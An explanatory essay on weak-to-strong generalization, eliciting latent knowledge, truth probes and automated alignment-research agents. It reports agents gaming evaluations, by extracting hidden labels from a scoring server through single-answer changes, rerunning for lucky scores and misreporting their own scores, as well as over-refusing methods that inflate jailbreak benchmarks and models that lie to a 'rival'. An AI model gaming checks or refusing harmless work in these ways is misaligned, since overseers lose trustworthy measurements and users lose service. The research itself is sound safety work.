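Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a version of this idea. In their setup, each task depends on one direction in the input, meaning one weighted combination of the numbers that describe the input. Pretraining has given the student a subspace for each task, a limited set of directions that includes the right one, but has not identified which one is right. The teacher is a small network that has learned the direction for a single task almost exactly. The student generates its own inputs, nearly all of them within the right subspace, and trains on a transformed version of the teacher's scores.

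The number of scores the student needs grows roughly as s^(3/2), where s is the dimension of the subspace. The dimension of the full input, d, does not matter. With d = 10,000 and s = 100, the student needs about 1,000 scores, ignoring constants and slowly growing factors, while a learner without the subspace would need at least about 10,000. Similarly, the program with the moth photographs needed only the names.

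The theorem explains why a student with the right prior structure needs so few labels, and how it can learn the task without losing other skills. It does not show the student outperforming its teacher on the task, because the student's guaranteed accuracy about the direction is never better than the teacher's. Awano and Suzuki also show that standard fine-tuning would damage skills that resemble the new one. That comparison changes both the teacher and the range of inputs, so the difference can't be attributed to the weak teacher alone. They tested the theory only on synthetic data.

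### Supervisors that know different things

Elicitation treats the supervisor as a pointer, but a weak supervisor may also know things that the student doesn't. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested this by measuring how alike two models' answers are. Accurate models agree often simply because both are right, so the measure subtracts the agreement one would expect by chance:

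similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their mistakes were independent, the models would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the questions. If they actually agree on 84%, their similarity is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. The full measure also accounts for each model's confidence and, on questions with several options, counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

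Goel and colleagues paired four small open models with three larger ones and ran the weak-to-strong experiment, with the confidence loss, on 15 of the language tasks. The student gained less on tasks where it was more similar to its supervisor, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain. The correlation shrank to −0.35 when they controlled for the difference in accuracy between the two models, so much of the original correlation reflects how much better the supervisor already was. The smaller correlation is still statistically significant, but it doesn't show that similarity causes the lower gain.

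Averaged over all the pairs and tasks, the accuracies were:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Supervisor | 79.2% |
| Student trained on the supervisor's labels | 82.5% |
| Student trained on correct labels | 86.3% |
| Supervisor and correctly trained student combined, counting a question if either is right | 89.2% |

The last row shows that the supervisor correctly answers some questions that the larger model misses even after training on correct labels. A student that combined both models' knowledge could therefore exceed the larger model's performance, which is usually treated as the ceiling.

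To separate the two sources of gain, Goel and colleagues looked at questions that either the weak supervisor or the student trained on correct labels got right, but not both. The student trained on the supervisor's labels got 71.9% of the questions that only the correctly trained student had right, which they attribute to elicitation. It also got 42.2% of those that only the supervisor had right, which they attribute to knowledge passed on by the supervisor. The first figure is good evidence that students do not simply copy their supervisor. The second is harder to interpret, because a student with a different training history would get some of those questions right by luck. A comparison with students trained by another supervisor of equal accuracy would help show how much of the 42.2% is luck.

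This account fits the chess networks, which outplayed the players they were trained on only when those players made varied mistakes. Among 130 language models, Goel and colleagues found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. If this trend continues, models may gain less from training on one another's labels.

### Which errors get through

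*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) shows that neither the supervisors' accuracy nor any amount of unlabelled data is enough, in general, to determine before training which supervisor a student should learn from. The students in the paper are linear learners scored by squared error. Such a student inherits the part of a supervisor's error that it can represent and filters out the rest, as in the example with the horizontal axis.

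Their main counterexample uses three independent coin flips, u, z and v, each worth +1 or −1. Two supervisors make these predictions:

supervisor 1: 2u + z + v

supervisor 2: −2u + z − v

The student can use u and z but cannot see v, so it learns 2u + z from the first supervisor and −2u + z from the second. The true answer is u/2 + v in one hypothetical world and −u/2 − v in the other.

| Average squared error | Truth is u/2 + v | Truth is −u/2 − v |
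|---|---|---|
| Supervisor 1 | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Student of supervisor 1 | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Supervisor 2 | 11.25 | 3.25 |
| Student of supervisor 2 | 8.25 | 4.25 |

In the first world, supervisor 1 uses v correctly, and its student does worse because it loses v. In the second world, the supervisor's use of v is a mistake, so losing v makes the student do better. The coin flips, the supervisors' predictions and the students' predictions are identical in both worlds, so someone without correct labels cannot tell whether training the student will help or which supervisor deserves more weight.

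A few correct labels can resolve this, because they only have to distinguish between the candidate students. With five supervisors, the candidates differ in at most four directions, however complex the student's representation is. The error in choosing the weights is then inversely proportional to the number of correct labels.

This is compatible with the finding that similarity predicts gains. Goel and colleagues report a tendency across real models and tasks, and their similarity measure itself needs correct labels to calculate chance agreement. Li and Cai show that this tendency does not always hold, but their experiments use only synthetic data, so it is still unclear how often accuracy misleads people choosing among real supervisors.

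### Learning a concept or picking one out

The strong language models went beyond the supervisor's labelling rule, since they were often right where the supervisor was wrong. But the intended target was still the one the makers of the datasets had chosen, and the supervisor had itself been trained on correct labels for that target.

There is good evidence that the students mostly used the weak labels to pick out knowledge they already had. Burns and colleagues gave their models five correctly answered examples in the input, without fine-tuning. On many of the tasks, this worked about as well as fine-tuning for the largest models. Five examples can show a model which question to answer, but they are too few to teach it much science or ethics.

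The researchers also used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. A probe trained on correct labels was 72% accurate on the original model. After they fine-tuned the model on weak labels, a new probe trained on correct labels was 78% accurate. Fine-tuning the whole original model on correct labels gave 82%. So training on partly wrong labels made the right answers easier to read from the activations. This suggests that the weak labels made an existing concept more salient, although fine-tuning may also have built some of the structure that the probe used. If the concept is already there, it might be possible to elicit it without labels, as other researchers have tried to do.

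Burns and colleagues warn that elicitation may have been unusually easy in their experiments, because the pretraining text, which people had written, probably included questions much like those in the tests. In such cases the model was recovering human knowledge that its supervisor lacked. A superhuman model's most important abilities might not appear in any text. Burns and colleagues tried to address this with image models trained on unlabeled photographs. The supervisor, an older network called AlexNet, was 56.6% accurate, and a student trained on its labels reached 64.2%, against a ceiling of 74.9%. Elicitation can therefore work on categories that a model has never seen named, though people had still defined these categories and could check every answer.

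The researchers' other main caveat is that a student might learn to imitate its supervisor instead of learning the intended concept. A large model trained on human writing is likely to be good at predicting what people will say, but these students had no special practice at predicting a small model's mistakes. To test what happens when imitation is easy, the researchers added to every question a sentence stating the supervisor's answer and asking what the student thought. The average gap recovered fell from about 20% to 0.2%, and from about 80% to 4.6% with the confidence loss.

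## The guarded diamond: labels that fit both the truth and its appearance

A model can learn to imitate the people who label its data even if they never make a mistake. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) uses a thought experiment about a diamond to show how this could happen. The report comes from the Alignment Research Center, which looks for training methods that would still work on AI systems that understand far more than people do.

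### A vault and two reporters

The diamond sits in a vault full of sensors and machinery. An AI system runs the machinery, using plans that are often too complicated for people to follow. Part of the system, the predictor, takes the camera footage so far and a possible plan, and outputs the footage the camera would record next. People judge whether predicted footage looks good, and the system searches for plans whose predicted footage they would approve.

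If a plan lets a thief replace the diamond with a convincing fake, the footage looks as good as it would if the diamond were safe. But the predictor's calculations probably reflect the swap, since predicting what the camera will show requires modeling what happens in the vault. Christiano and colleagues call such information, which the model uses but does not output, latent knowledge.

To get at this knowledge, engineers could attach a second output to the predictor, called a reporter, which uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" People can reliably label only the easy cases, in which a weaker AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. Suppose the engineers train the reporter on these cases and every label is correct.

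Two different reporters would fit the labels. The direct translator translates what the predictor has worked out into an answer to the question. If the predictor tracks what is at each point in space, the direct translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether it is inside the vault. The human simulator gives the answer a person would reach from the plan and the predicted footage alone.

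| Case | Is the diamond in the vault? | Training label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief carries the diamond out in full view | No | No | No | No |
| A thief tapes a crumpled photograph over the lens | No | No | No | No |
| A thief leaves a perfect replica | No | None | No | Yes |
| A hidden fault makes the pedestal look empty | Yes | None | Yes | No |

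Unlike the birch moth labels, some of which were wrong and could have been corrected by better annotators, these labels are all correct. The intended target is whether the diamond is in the vault, and the labelling rule is whether a person would conclude that it is. Both give the same label to every training example, so a reporter that learned either one would have a training error of zero. More labels of the same kind, or a test on new examples of that kind, would not show which reporter training has produced. As with the mushroom cut-offs between 5 and 8 centimetres, the outcome depends on which function the learner is biased towards. The same correct labels could produce a model that reports only what the annotators would conclude, or one that reports whether the diamond is there even when they cannot tell.

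A few wrong labels would make the human simulator fit the data better than the direct translator. If fakes fooled the annotators on 20 of 10,000 examples, the direct translator's answers would differ from 20 labels, while the human simulator's would match them all. Christiano and colleagues mostly set such mistakes aside, because the problem exists even when every label is correct.

### Fixes and counterexamples

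The report tests proposals on paper. A "builder" proposes a method for training the reporter, and a "breaker" describes a situation in which that method would produce something like the human simulator. One plausible counterexample is enough to reject a proposal, because Christiano and colleagues want a method that works however capable AI becomes. Their counterexamples therefore show only that a method could fail, not that it usually would.

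One proposal is to collect labels for cases that an onlooker would get wrong. A trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and then labels what happened. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses and the operator exploits number 9. Observers who think only of numbers 12, 17 and 90 will see nothing wrong, so a reporter that imitates them will contradict the operator's label. But a reporter that imitates a more thorough observer, who checks all 100 weaknesses, will fit the operator's labels and still miss an attack that relies on physics no person understands.

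Another proposal is to penalise complexity, so that training minimises

error on the labels + λ × complexity of the reporter

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Both reporters have zero error, so the simpler one wins. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason about the world, while the direct translator may need only the definitions of a few concepts. But the human simulator stays the same size however large the predictor becomes, whereas the definitions may grow. If the predictor represents the vault as solid objects, finding the diamond is easy. If it represents the vault as atoms or fields, the direct translator has to build the concept of a diamond out of those, which could eventually take more than a model of a person does.

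Penalising computation time looks more promising. The predictor has already computed what happened, so the direct translator can look up the answer, while the human simulator has to draw a conclusion from the footage. The counterexample is again a huge predictor. If it tracks ten trillion quantities, looking up an answer may be slow. Imitating a person may be quick if the training cases are simple. Christiano and colleagues do not consider this decisive, because harder training cases might give the direct translator a lasting advantage.

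The Alignment Research Center later held a contest for further proposals on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). One idea in its *ELK prize results* uses pairs of worlds with identical footage. In one the diamond is safe, and in the other a thief has hacked the camera. The human simulator gives the same answers in both, so training could reward a reporter for answering differently. But a reporter that always gave the opposite of the right answer would earn the same reward as a truthful one.

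In 2021 Christiano put the chance that a solution exists for the worst case at perhaps 50%.

### Looking for truth by its consistency

Researchers have also tried to find, without using labels, what a language model represents as true. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) starts from the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. Its method, contrast-consistent search, turns each yes-or-no question into two statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It runs the model on both and records the activations, then subtracts the average activation for each kind of ending so that the words "Yes" and "No" themselves matter less.

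A probe on these activations gives the two statements probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true. Training minimises the average over all questions of

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second term stops the probe from assigning 0.5 to everything. Its penalty is 0.25 when both probabilities are 0.5, but only 0.01 when they are 0.9 and 0.1.

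Across five models and ten sets of questions, these probes were right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for probes trained on correct labels. Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This lowered one model's accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's rose from 82.1% to 83.8%, so the probe had found something in that model more reliable than its output. The probe could not determine which of its two answers meant "true", so the researchers scored it both ways and kept the better result, which requires correct labels.

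Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can minimize the penalty without tracking truth. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it mentions a banana, a probe can output p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 when the question has the property, and the reverse when it does not. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and the smaller one is always 0, so the penalty is zero.

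Farquhar and colleagues showed that this also happens in practice. When they added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews, the probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and many probes separated the two words perfectly. When the prompts gave the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion instead of whether the review was positive. They add that these probes may only have been detecting whether Alice's word matched the word at the end of the prompt.

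They expect similar trouble for methods with more elaborate consistency tests. A person's beliefs are also largely consistent, and representing what various people believe helps a model predict human writing. A consistency test may therefore fail to separate the direct translator from the human simulator.

Recent stress tests support this concern. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested consistency probes and other methods that use no correct labels for the task itself. On school mathematics problems, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy when the prompt indicated that a character agreed with a randomly chosen solution, whereas extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points. When the prompt asked whether a political claim was true, every method except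 some ensembles of probes tracked the claim's political leaning more closely than its truth. The methods seem to pick out whichever feature is most salient to the model. Canavan and colleagues warn that people might not notice such failures in real use, since they would use these methods where they had no correct answers to check against.

### Is truth the easier concept to learn?

Christiano and colleagues themselves found it plausible that training on easy questions would produce the direct translator, because the predictor already has to understand the situation and translating that understanding may be the most natural way to answer. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) makes a version of this argument for language models. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions before complicated ones. If a pretrained model already represents what people care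 about, the intended behaviour may be a simpler fit to their feedback than a detailed model of their mistakes. The paper cites the weak-to-strong experiments as support.

Several tests of probes also support it. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes generalise reasonably well with limited supervision. Canavan and colleagues trained a probe only on true and false comparisons of numbers, then used it to detect malicious computer commands. They measured AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. The probe scored 0.87 with a large model but only 0.67 with a smaller one.

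A probe can do very well on simple facts and still have learned something other than truth. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple factual statements were almost perfect from the fourth layer onwards. But in layers 4 to 10 they ranked negated statements almost exactly backwards, as one might expect if they had learned which words belong together. Probes in the middle layers handled both kinds of statement well. The training labels were the same at every layer, but what the probes learned from them depended on the layer.

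Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested how well such probes work on kinds of truth they weren't trained on. Probes trained on one of five kinds (definitions, facts, logic, fiction or ethics) worked well on the other four. They did poorly on sycophantic lying, in which a model abandons its original answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. Probes trained on other kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the pretrained versions of two Llama models, and 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions.

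A probe trained on every kind of case, including sycophancy, did well on all of them. So these models seem to represent truth in a fairly general way, but labels for ordinary facts were not enough to identify it when the user was wrong. Those are the cases that matter for the vault, because in them a person's belief differs from the truth.

The closest experimental parallel to the vault is a small game in *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026). The prompt gives a language model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should tell the bit to an ally and give the opposite answer to a rival. In conversations with allies, the true bit and the answer the game calls for are always the same, so a probe trained on those conversations could be tracking either.

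One model, trained by reward, lied to the rival in every test conversation. The probe trained on conversations with allies scored 0.006 when Jayabahu tested it on conversations with rivals, so it ranked the bits almost exactly backwards. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation, with the true bit as the label, scored 1.000, so the activations still contained the truth. But the first probe behaved as if it had learned which answer to give in the game.

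That did not always happen. Two other models gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, and in those models the probes trained on conversations with allies scored 0.815 and 0.969. In another test, Jayabahu compared two probes on the same model. Both were perfect on new conversations with allies, but they scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same conversations with rivals. Their training examples differed only in the system prompt (the standing instructions to the model), so a seemingly unimportant change determined which of two meanings the probe learned.

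The game is very simple, and because the prompt contains the bit, the successful probes may just have been reading a stored copy of it. The probe trained on both kinds of conversation also had about twice as many examples and, more importantly, correct labels for the conversations in which the model lied. For the vault, the equivalent would be correct labels for the cases in which people are fooled, which nobody can supply.

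### Reporters for present-day models

Researchers now build systems that resemble the reporter, such as activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions in ordinary language about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, report that training on diverse tasks produced oracles that generalised to new settings and matched or beat the best existing methods on model-auditing tests. However, *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) notes that a concept can be present in the activations even when the oracle cannot put it into words.

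A related method needs no labelled answers. One model describes an activation in words, and a second model tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports that the descriptions are readable and informative but also contain false claims about the text that produced the activation, and that further training does not make these claims less frequent. A good reconstruction, like a correct label, is compatible with more than one description.

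Harris and colleagues instead tell the model how reliable each piece of feedback is. They trained a small language model to judge whether a user's answer to a simple addition problem was right. Correctly rejecting a wrong answer always earned a reward of 1, while approving it earned between 0.5 and 1.5, depending on how suggestible the imagined evaluator was, which each prompt stated. After training, the researchers described the evaluator as not suggestible at all, a setting the model had never encountered. Its accuracy averaged 73.8% over nine runs, against 51.5% for models trained without the descriptions, although three of the nine runs stayed sycophantic. The method depends on someone knowing how far to trust each judgement, and a person looking at a perfect replica of the diamond would not know that their own judgement was unreliable.

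## Searching over labellings and training methods, scored on a few trusted labels

When several functions fit the labels equally well, people could generate many candidates and keep the one that scores best on a few trusted labels, rather than let the learner's tendencies determine which function it learns. With a fast enough computer, a few trusted labels might then replace a large labelled dataset.

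Makrehchi analyses an extreme form of this idea under the name "reversed supervision". People normally train a model on a small labelled set, A, and then use it on a much larger unlabelled set, B. Because A is small, the model tends to learn its peculiarities and do poorly on B. Reversed supervision swaps the two sets:

1. Guess a label for every item in B.
2. Train a model on B with the guessed labels.
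3. Measure the model's error on A, where people trust the labels.
4. Repeat with other guesses, and keep the one whose model has the lowest error.

### Why faster computers don't rescue the search

With two classes, n items in B have 2ⁿ possible labellings. For 100 items, that is about 1.27 × 10³⁰. A computer that trained and scored a billion models a second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all.

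A machine that is L times faster divides the time by L. This helps very little, because a thousandfold speed-up allows only about ten more items in the same time. Makrehchi also considers machines whose advantage grows with the size of the problem. If L grows like a power of n, n^α, the time is proportional to 2ⁿ/n^α, which Makrehchi mistakenly treats as having the same order as 2ⁿ. Two quantities have the same order only if their ratio stays between two positive constants, and here the ratio is 1/n^α, which shrinks towards zero. But the conclusion still holds, since each extra item nearly doubles the time when n is large. Only a speed-up that grew exponentially with n would help much.

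A quantum computer could use Grover's algorithm, which searches N possibilities in roughly √N steps. For 100 items, that means about 2⁵⁰ steps, or 13 days at a billion steps a second. For 200 items, it means about 2¹⁰⁰ steps, or 40 trillion years again. Makrehchi adds that every step would have to train and test a model in quantum form, which could cancel the advantage.

### Ten trusted labels and a hundred guesses

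A deeper problem than the running time is that many labellings get the same score. Suppose A has 10 items and B has 100. A model can get from 0 to 10 of the trusted items right, so there are only 11 possible scores for the 1.27 × 10³⁰ labellings of B, and at least 1.15 × 10²⁹ of them must share a score.

A huge number of labellings could easily tie for the top score. If random labellings of B led to models whose answers on A were like coin flips, one labelling in 1,024 would produce a perfect score. About 1.24 × 10²⁷ labellings would then tie, and a search would typically find one of them after about a thousand tries, but no one could tell from the scores which of them was correct. Makrehchi puts the chance of guessing the best labelling at 1 in 2ⁿ, which assumes that only one labelling is best.

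Unlimited computing would not break the tie. Ten yes-or-no labels supply at most 10 bits, while picking out one labelling of 100 unrelated items takes 100 bits. No calculation on the trusted labels can add to those 10 bits, by the data-processing inequality. A learner with no prior structure would do even worse, because it would treat every item as unrelated to the rest. The guessed labels on B would then have no effect on its answers about A, so the scores would not favour any labelling over another.

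Makrehchi concludes that people must still supply a first trusted set. The ties support this conclusion better than the running time does, because the ties would remain even if every calculation were instant.

### A single threshold

Prior knowledge about how the labels are structured can greatly reduce the number of labellings to search. Suppose the items are mushrooms with different cap widths, and we know that every mushroom wider than some cut-off is poisonous and every narrower one is edible. A labelling of the 100 unlabelled mushrooms then depends only on how many fall below the cut-off. That number can be anything from 0 to 100, so only 101 labellings remain, and a laptop could try them all. If we didn't know whether the wide or the narrow mushrooms were poisonous, there would be 200.

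The ten trusted labels may still be too few to single out one labelling. If the trusted mushrooms are spread evenly among the others, about nine unlabelled ones lie between the widest trusted edible mushroom and the narrowest trusted poisonous one. The cut-off could be anywhere in that gap, which leaves about ten labellings tied. Under the threshold assumption, ten labels can form only 11 different patterns, so they supply at most 3.5 bits of information, while choosing among 101 labellings takes 6.7 bits.

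Someone who can choose which mushrooms to test does better. Testing the middle one rules out about half the labellings, testing the middle one of those still undecided rules out about half of the rest, and seven tests are enough to determine all 100 labels. Choosing which examples to label is called active learning, and Makrehchi lists it among the ways to cut the cost of labelling.

This method assumes that a single cut-off separates poisonous mushrooms from safe ones. If only medium-sized mushrooms were poisonous, the search would still return a labelling with a single cut-off. Ten evenly spread labels might reveal the mistake, because there might be no single cut-off that fits them all. The seven tests chosen by halving could never reveal it, because whatever the answers were, some cut-off would fit them.

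### Overfitting to the trusted set

Even when a search finds a good candidate, its score on the trusted set is likely to be higher than its true accuracy. If 1,000 models guess at random on ten yes-or-no questions, there is a 62% chance that at least one gets all ten right. Choosing a model by its score can favour one that was lucky on those items, which is a form of overfitting.

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, use a standard bound to limit this effect. Suppose a search can end in at most M different models, and that the trusted labels play no part in determining what those models are, only which one wins. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model's error rate on n randomly drawn trusted items is within

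√(ln(2M/δ) / 2n)

of its true error rate. With 1,000 models and δ at 5%, the margin is 73 percentage points for 10 trusted labels and 3.3 points for 5,000. The number of models appears inside a logarithm, so a large trusted set can withstand a very long search. With 5,000 trusted labels, the margin would be only 8.5 points even for a search through all 2¹⁰⁰ labellings. But people who had 5,000 trusted labels would hardly need to guess another hundred.

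Bertran and colleagues also tested how much real searches overfit. They ran research agents (AI systems that write code and run experiments by themselves) on eight tasks ranging from census data to language modelling. Each agent repeatedly changed a training program and received feedback from a validation set, a set of trusted labels used to choose between models.

In one experiment, the agent was told only whether each new model beat its best one so far, which is one bit of feedback per submission. With 50 submissions, there are about 14 million possible patterns of feedback leading up to a seventh improvement, so by then the agent has received less than 24 bits of information. These agents did at least as well as agents that saw full numerical scores. In another experiment, a model summarised each winning strategy in at most 32 or 64 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A fresh agent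 given a 32-token summary and the training data, but no validation set, largely reproduced the original performance. For one language model, 16 tokens were enough but 8 were not.

These searches took only a little information from the trusted labels. A 16-token summary works because the agent reading it already has a lot of machine learning knowledge. But when Bertran and colleagues gave agents access to the validation data and told them to maximise the score by any means, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on fresh data at 38 of 102 checkpoints. New agents working from short summaries could not reproduce this advantage.

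*AIRA_2* (2026), a paper on research agents, cites less reassuring evidence from experiments by Toledo and colleagues on machine-learning competitions. Agents won medals 9 to 13 percentage points more often when the researchers picked each final entry by its test score instead of its validation score. *AIRA_2* attributes the gap to both overfitting and agents gaming the scores they reported for themselves. The comparison probably overstates the problem, because choosing by test score also favours entries that scored well on the test by luck.

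### Agents that search for training methods

Searching through training methods is more promising than searching through labellings one at a time. Each method produces a model that labels every item, so a search over methods is also a search over labellings, limited to those that a sensible training method would produce.

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes a search of this kind. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) presents the work to a general audience. AI agents had to find better ways to train a strong model on a weak model's labels. The weak model had half a billion parameters and the strong model four billion. In the main task, the strong model predicted which of two chatbot responses people preferred. The agents tried to maximise the performance gap recovered, a score that is 1 when the strong model does as well as it would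 if trained on correct labels.

The researchers started nine copies of the language model Claude Opus 4.6 and gave each a different, deliberately vague direction, such as reweighting the training data. The copies chose their own experiments and shared findings and code. They had no access to the correct labels, so they sent predictions to a server, which returned a score.

Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after five more days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000. When the researchers did not assign different directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made less progress, but still reached almost three times the human score.

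Several of the methods they found use the student's prior structure to decide which of the supervisor's labels to believe:

- A method that scored 0.78 estimates how reliable the supervisor is on each kind of example, much as Dawid and Skene estimated the error rates of observers. It combines this estimate with the student's own leaning to work out how probable each answer is, then trains the student on those probabilities.
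- A method that scored 0.75 discards half the training examples. It favours examples whose label matches the labels of others that the student represents as similar.
- A method that scored 0.93 trains a consistency probe on the student's activations and gives more weight to examples where the probe and the supervisor agree. It then adjusts the student to give the same verdict when the two responses swap places.

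### Gaming the score

The agents could submit predictions any number of times. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this turned their test set into a validation set, so the 0.97 may partly reflect overfitting. The agents also raised the score in ways that none of the researchers had predicted.

In a task about checking mathematical answers, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it had the student choose that answer without using the supervisor. In a task about checking code, agents grouped the solutions by the language model that wrote them and worked out which groups were more often correct. Some wrote tests and ran the code, which helps show whether a program works but avoids the problem of learning from a weak supervisor. Other agents trained the student from many random starting points, kept the version with the best score, and used it to train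 the next one.

Agents also extracted correct labels from the server by changing only one answer and checking whether the score went up or down. They did this for each of the five questions they were least sure about. The same method would work on the ten trusted items in the earlier example. One submission gives the total number right, nine more reveal nine labels, and the total then gives the tenth. Limiting submissions stopped such tricks only when the limit was as low as about ten over hundreds of hours of work.

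Anthropic states that the researchers detected these entries and disqualified them. They then tried two of the methods from the chat task on the mathematics and code tasks, allowing changes only to the methods' settings. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, about twice the human baseline on code. This is good evidence that its success did not depend only on the peculiarities of one test set. The other method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made performance on code worse. It relies heavily on the student's own untrained judgements, which are much weaker for code.

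In a trial on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, one method raised performance by only 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Anthropic's post describes this method as the agents' most effective, but the full report identifies it as the one that scored 0.78, so the trial provides no evidence about how the best method would do on a large model. Wen and colleagues think the method failed because the large model's initial preferences, measured with a simple forced choice, were too weak to correct the labels. If they are right, the signal they gave the method lacked the prior structure it needed.

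### Ten alignment failures

In a later project, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents search for ways to correct bad behaviour in small open models. They chose ten failures for which researchers already had standard tests. For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked for up to 48 hours. The agents had about 30 minutes to train a model of between two and seven billion parameters with each method they proposed.

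Chen and colleagues scored each method by the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model and a perfect result. They took the geometric mean of this share across three to five benchmarks. With two benchmarks, for example, closing 80% of the gap on one and 20% on the other would count as √(0.8 × 0.2) = 40%. A method scored zero overall if there was any benchmark it didn't improve. They also rejected methods that significantly harmed the model's general abilities. The agents never saw the test questions, and another model checked their code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on a stronger model's answers.

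The paper's first version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), gives the share of the gap that the best method closed for each failure:

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the user's goal | 96% |
| Deception | States something it represents as false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it processes | 79% |
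| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape its answer | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals personal information where it should not | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
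| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

These scores are probably a little high because they are the best from long searches. But for every failure, the top-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark hidden from the agents. The methods that Chen and colleagues selected for further testing also helped on larger models. These methods reduced bad behaviour in almost every comparison in Petri, an auditing tool in which one model tries to provoke another over several turns of conversation.

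Using several benchmarks seems to have been essential. When Chen and colleagues scored a team on a single prompt-injection benchmark, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two others, it closed 2.0% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other, widening the gap by 11.9%. They repeated the test with three teams working on jailbreaks, each scored on a different benchmark. Every team improved on its own benchmark, but the average change on the others was close to zero.

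The agents had not seen the test questions, so they could not have memorised the answers. They had found methods that suited one benchmark's version of the failure. More questions of the same kind would not have helped, just as more labels from easy cases would not distinguish between the two reporters in the diamond vault.

The search also found methods that scored well because of what the benchmarks didn't measure. A model that refuses every request will never comply with a jailbreak. On one benchmark, methods that made models refuse too many harmless requests closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for acceptable methods. People had to add a separate requirement that the model keep answering harmless requests.

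Methods that scored higher on the benchmarks did not always do better in the audits. For deception, Petri's score for bad behaviour was 8.1 with one of the worst methods, 5.4 with a middling one and 5.7 with the best. For prompt injection, the scores were 7.8, 2.5 and 2.1. Chen and colleagues checked only these two failures and are cautious about the reason. The benchmarks may have provided no further useful signal, or the small models may have been close to the safest behaviour they could reach.

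The researchers detected cheating in only 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, the agent reran the same method to try for a higher score by chance.

Chen and colleagues also tried a more realistic case, in which Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Training on about 2,400 examples closed 65% of the gap across all ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model. But the agent had been optimising for the same Petri audit that produced the 65%, so an independent test might give a lower figure.

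### Where the winning methods came from

Much of what the agents used came from people. Each search began with a review of published research, and 98% of the methods for sycophancy built on the same idea from a 2023 paper. In a test on sycophancy, removing the literature review lowered the best score from 29.4% to 20.7%, although Chen and colleagues ran each version only once. The agents' best method beat the best proposal from a group of 28 human researchers on all seven failures that the group worked on. The comparison favoured the agents because they could test and improve about 150 methods per failure, while the people could not revise their proposals.

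Much of the rest came from the target models themselves. About 74% of the methods trained the target model on its own outputs. For example, a small model correctly answered that Canberra is the capital of Australia, but changed its answer if the user offered a tip for a different one. An agent collected the model's answers to neutral questions and trained the model to give the same answers under pressure. The agent also included pairs of examples that differed only in whether a planted statement was true, so that the model would not learn to contradict every statement. This is elicitation, because the model already had the right answer.

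These searches seem to find what the scoring labels and prior structure already determine. This can still be a discovery. The number 8,633 determines its prime factors, 89 and 97, but most people would have to work to find them. Before the agents' search, the researchers had recovered 0.23 of the performance gap and had not found a way to get near 0.97. The agents found a better way to reach a target that people had already specified through the benchmarks and their labels.

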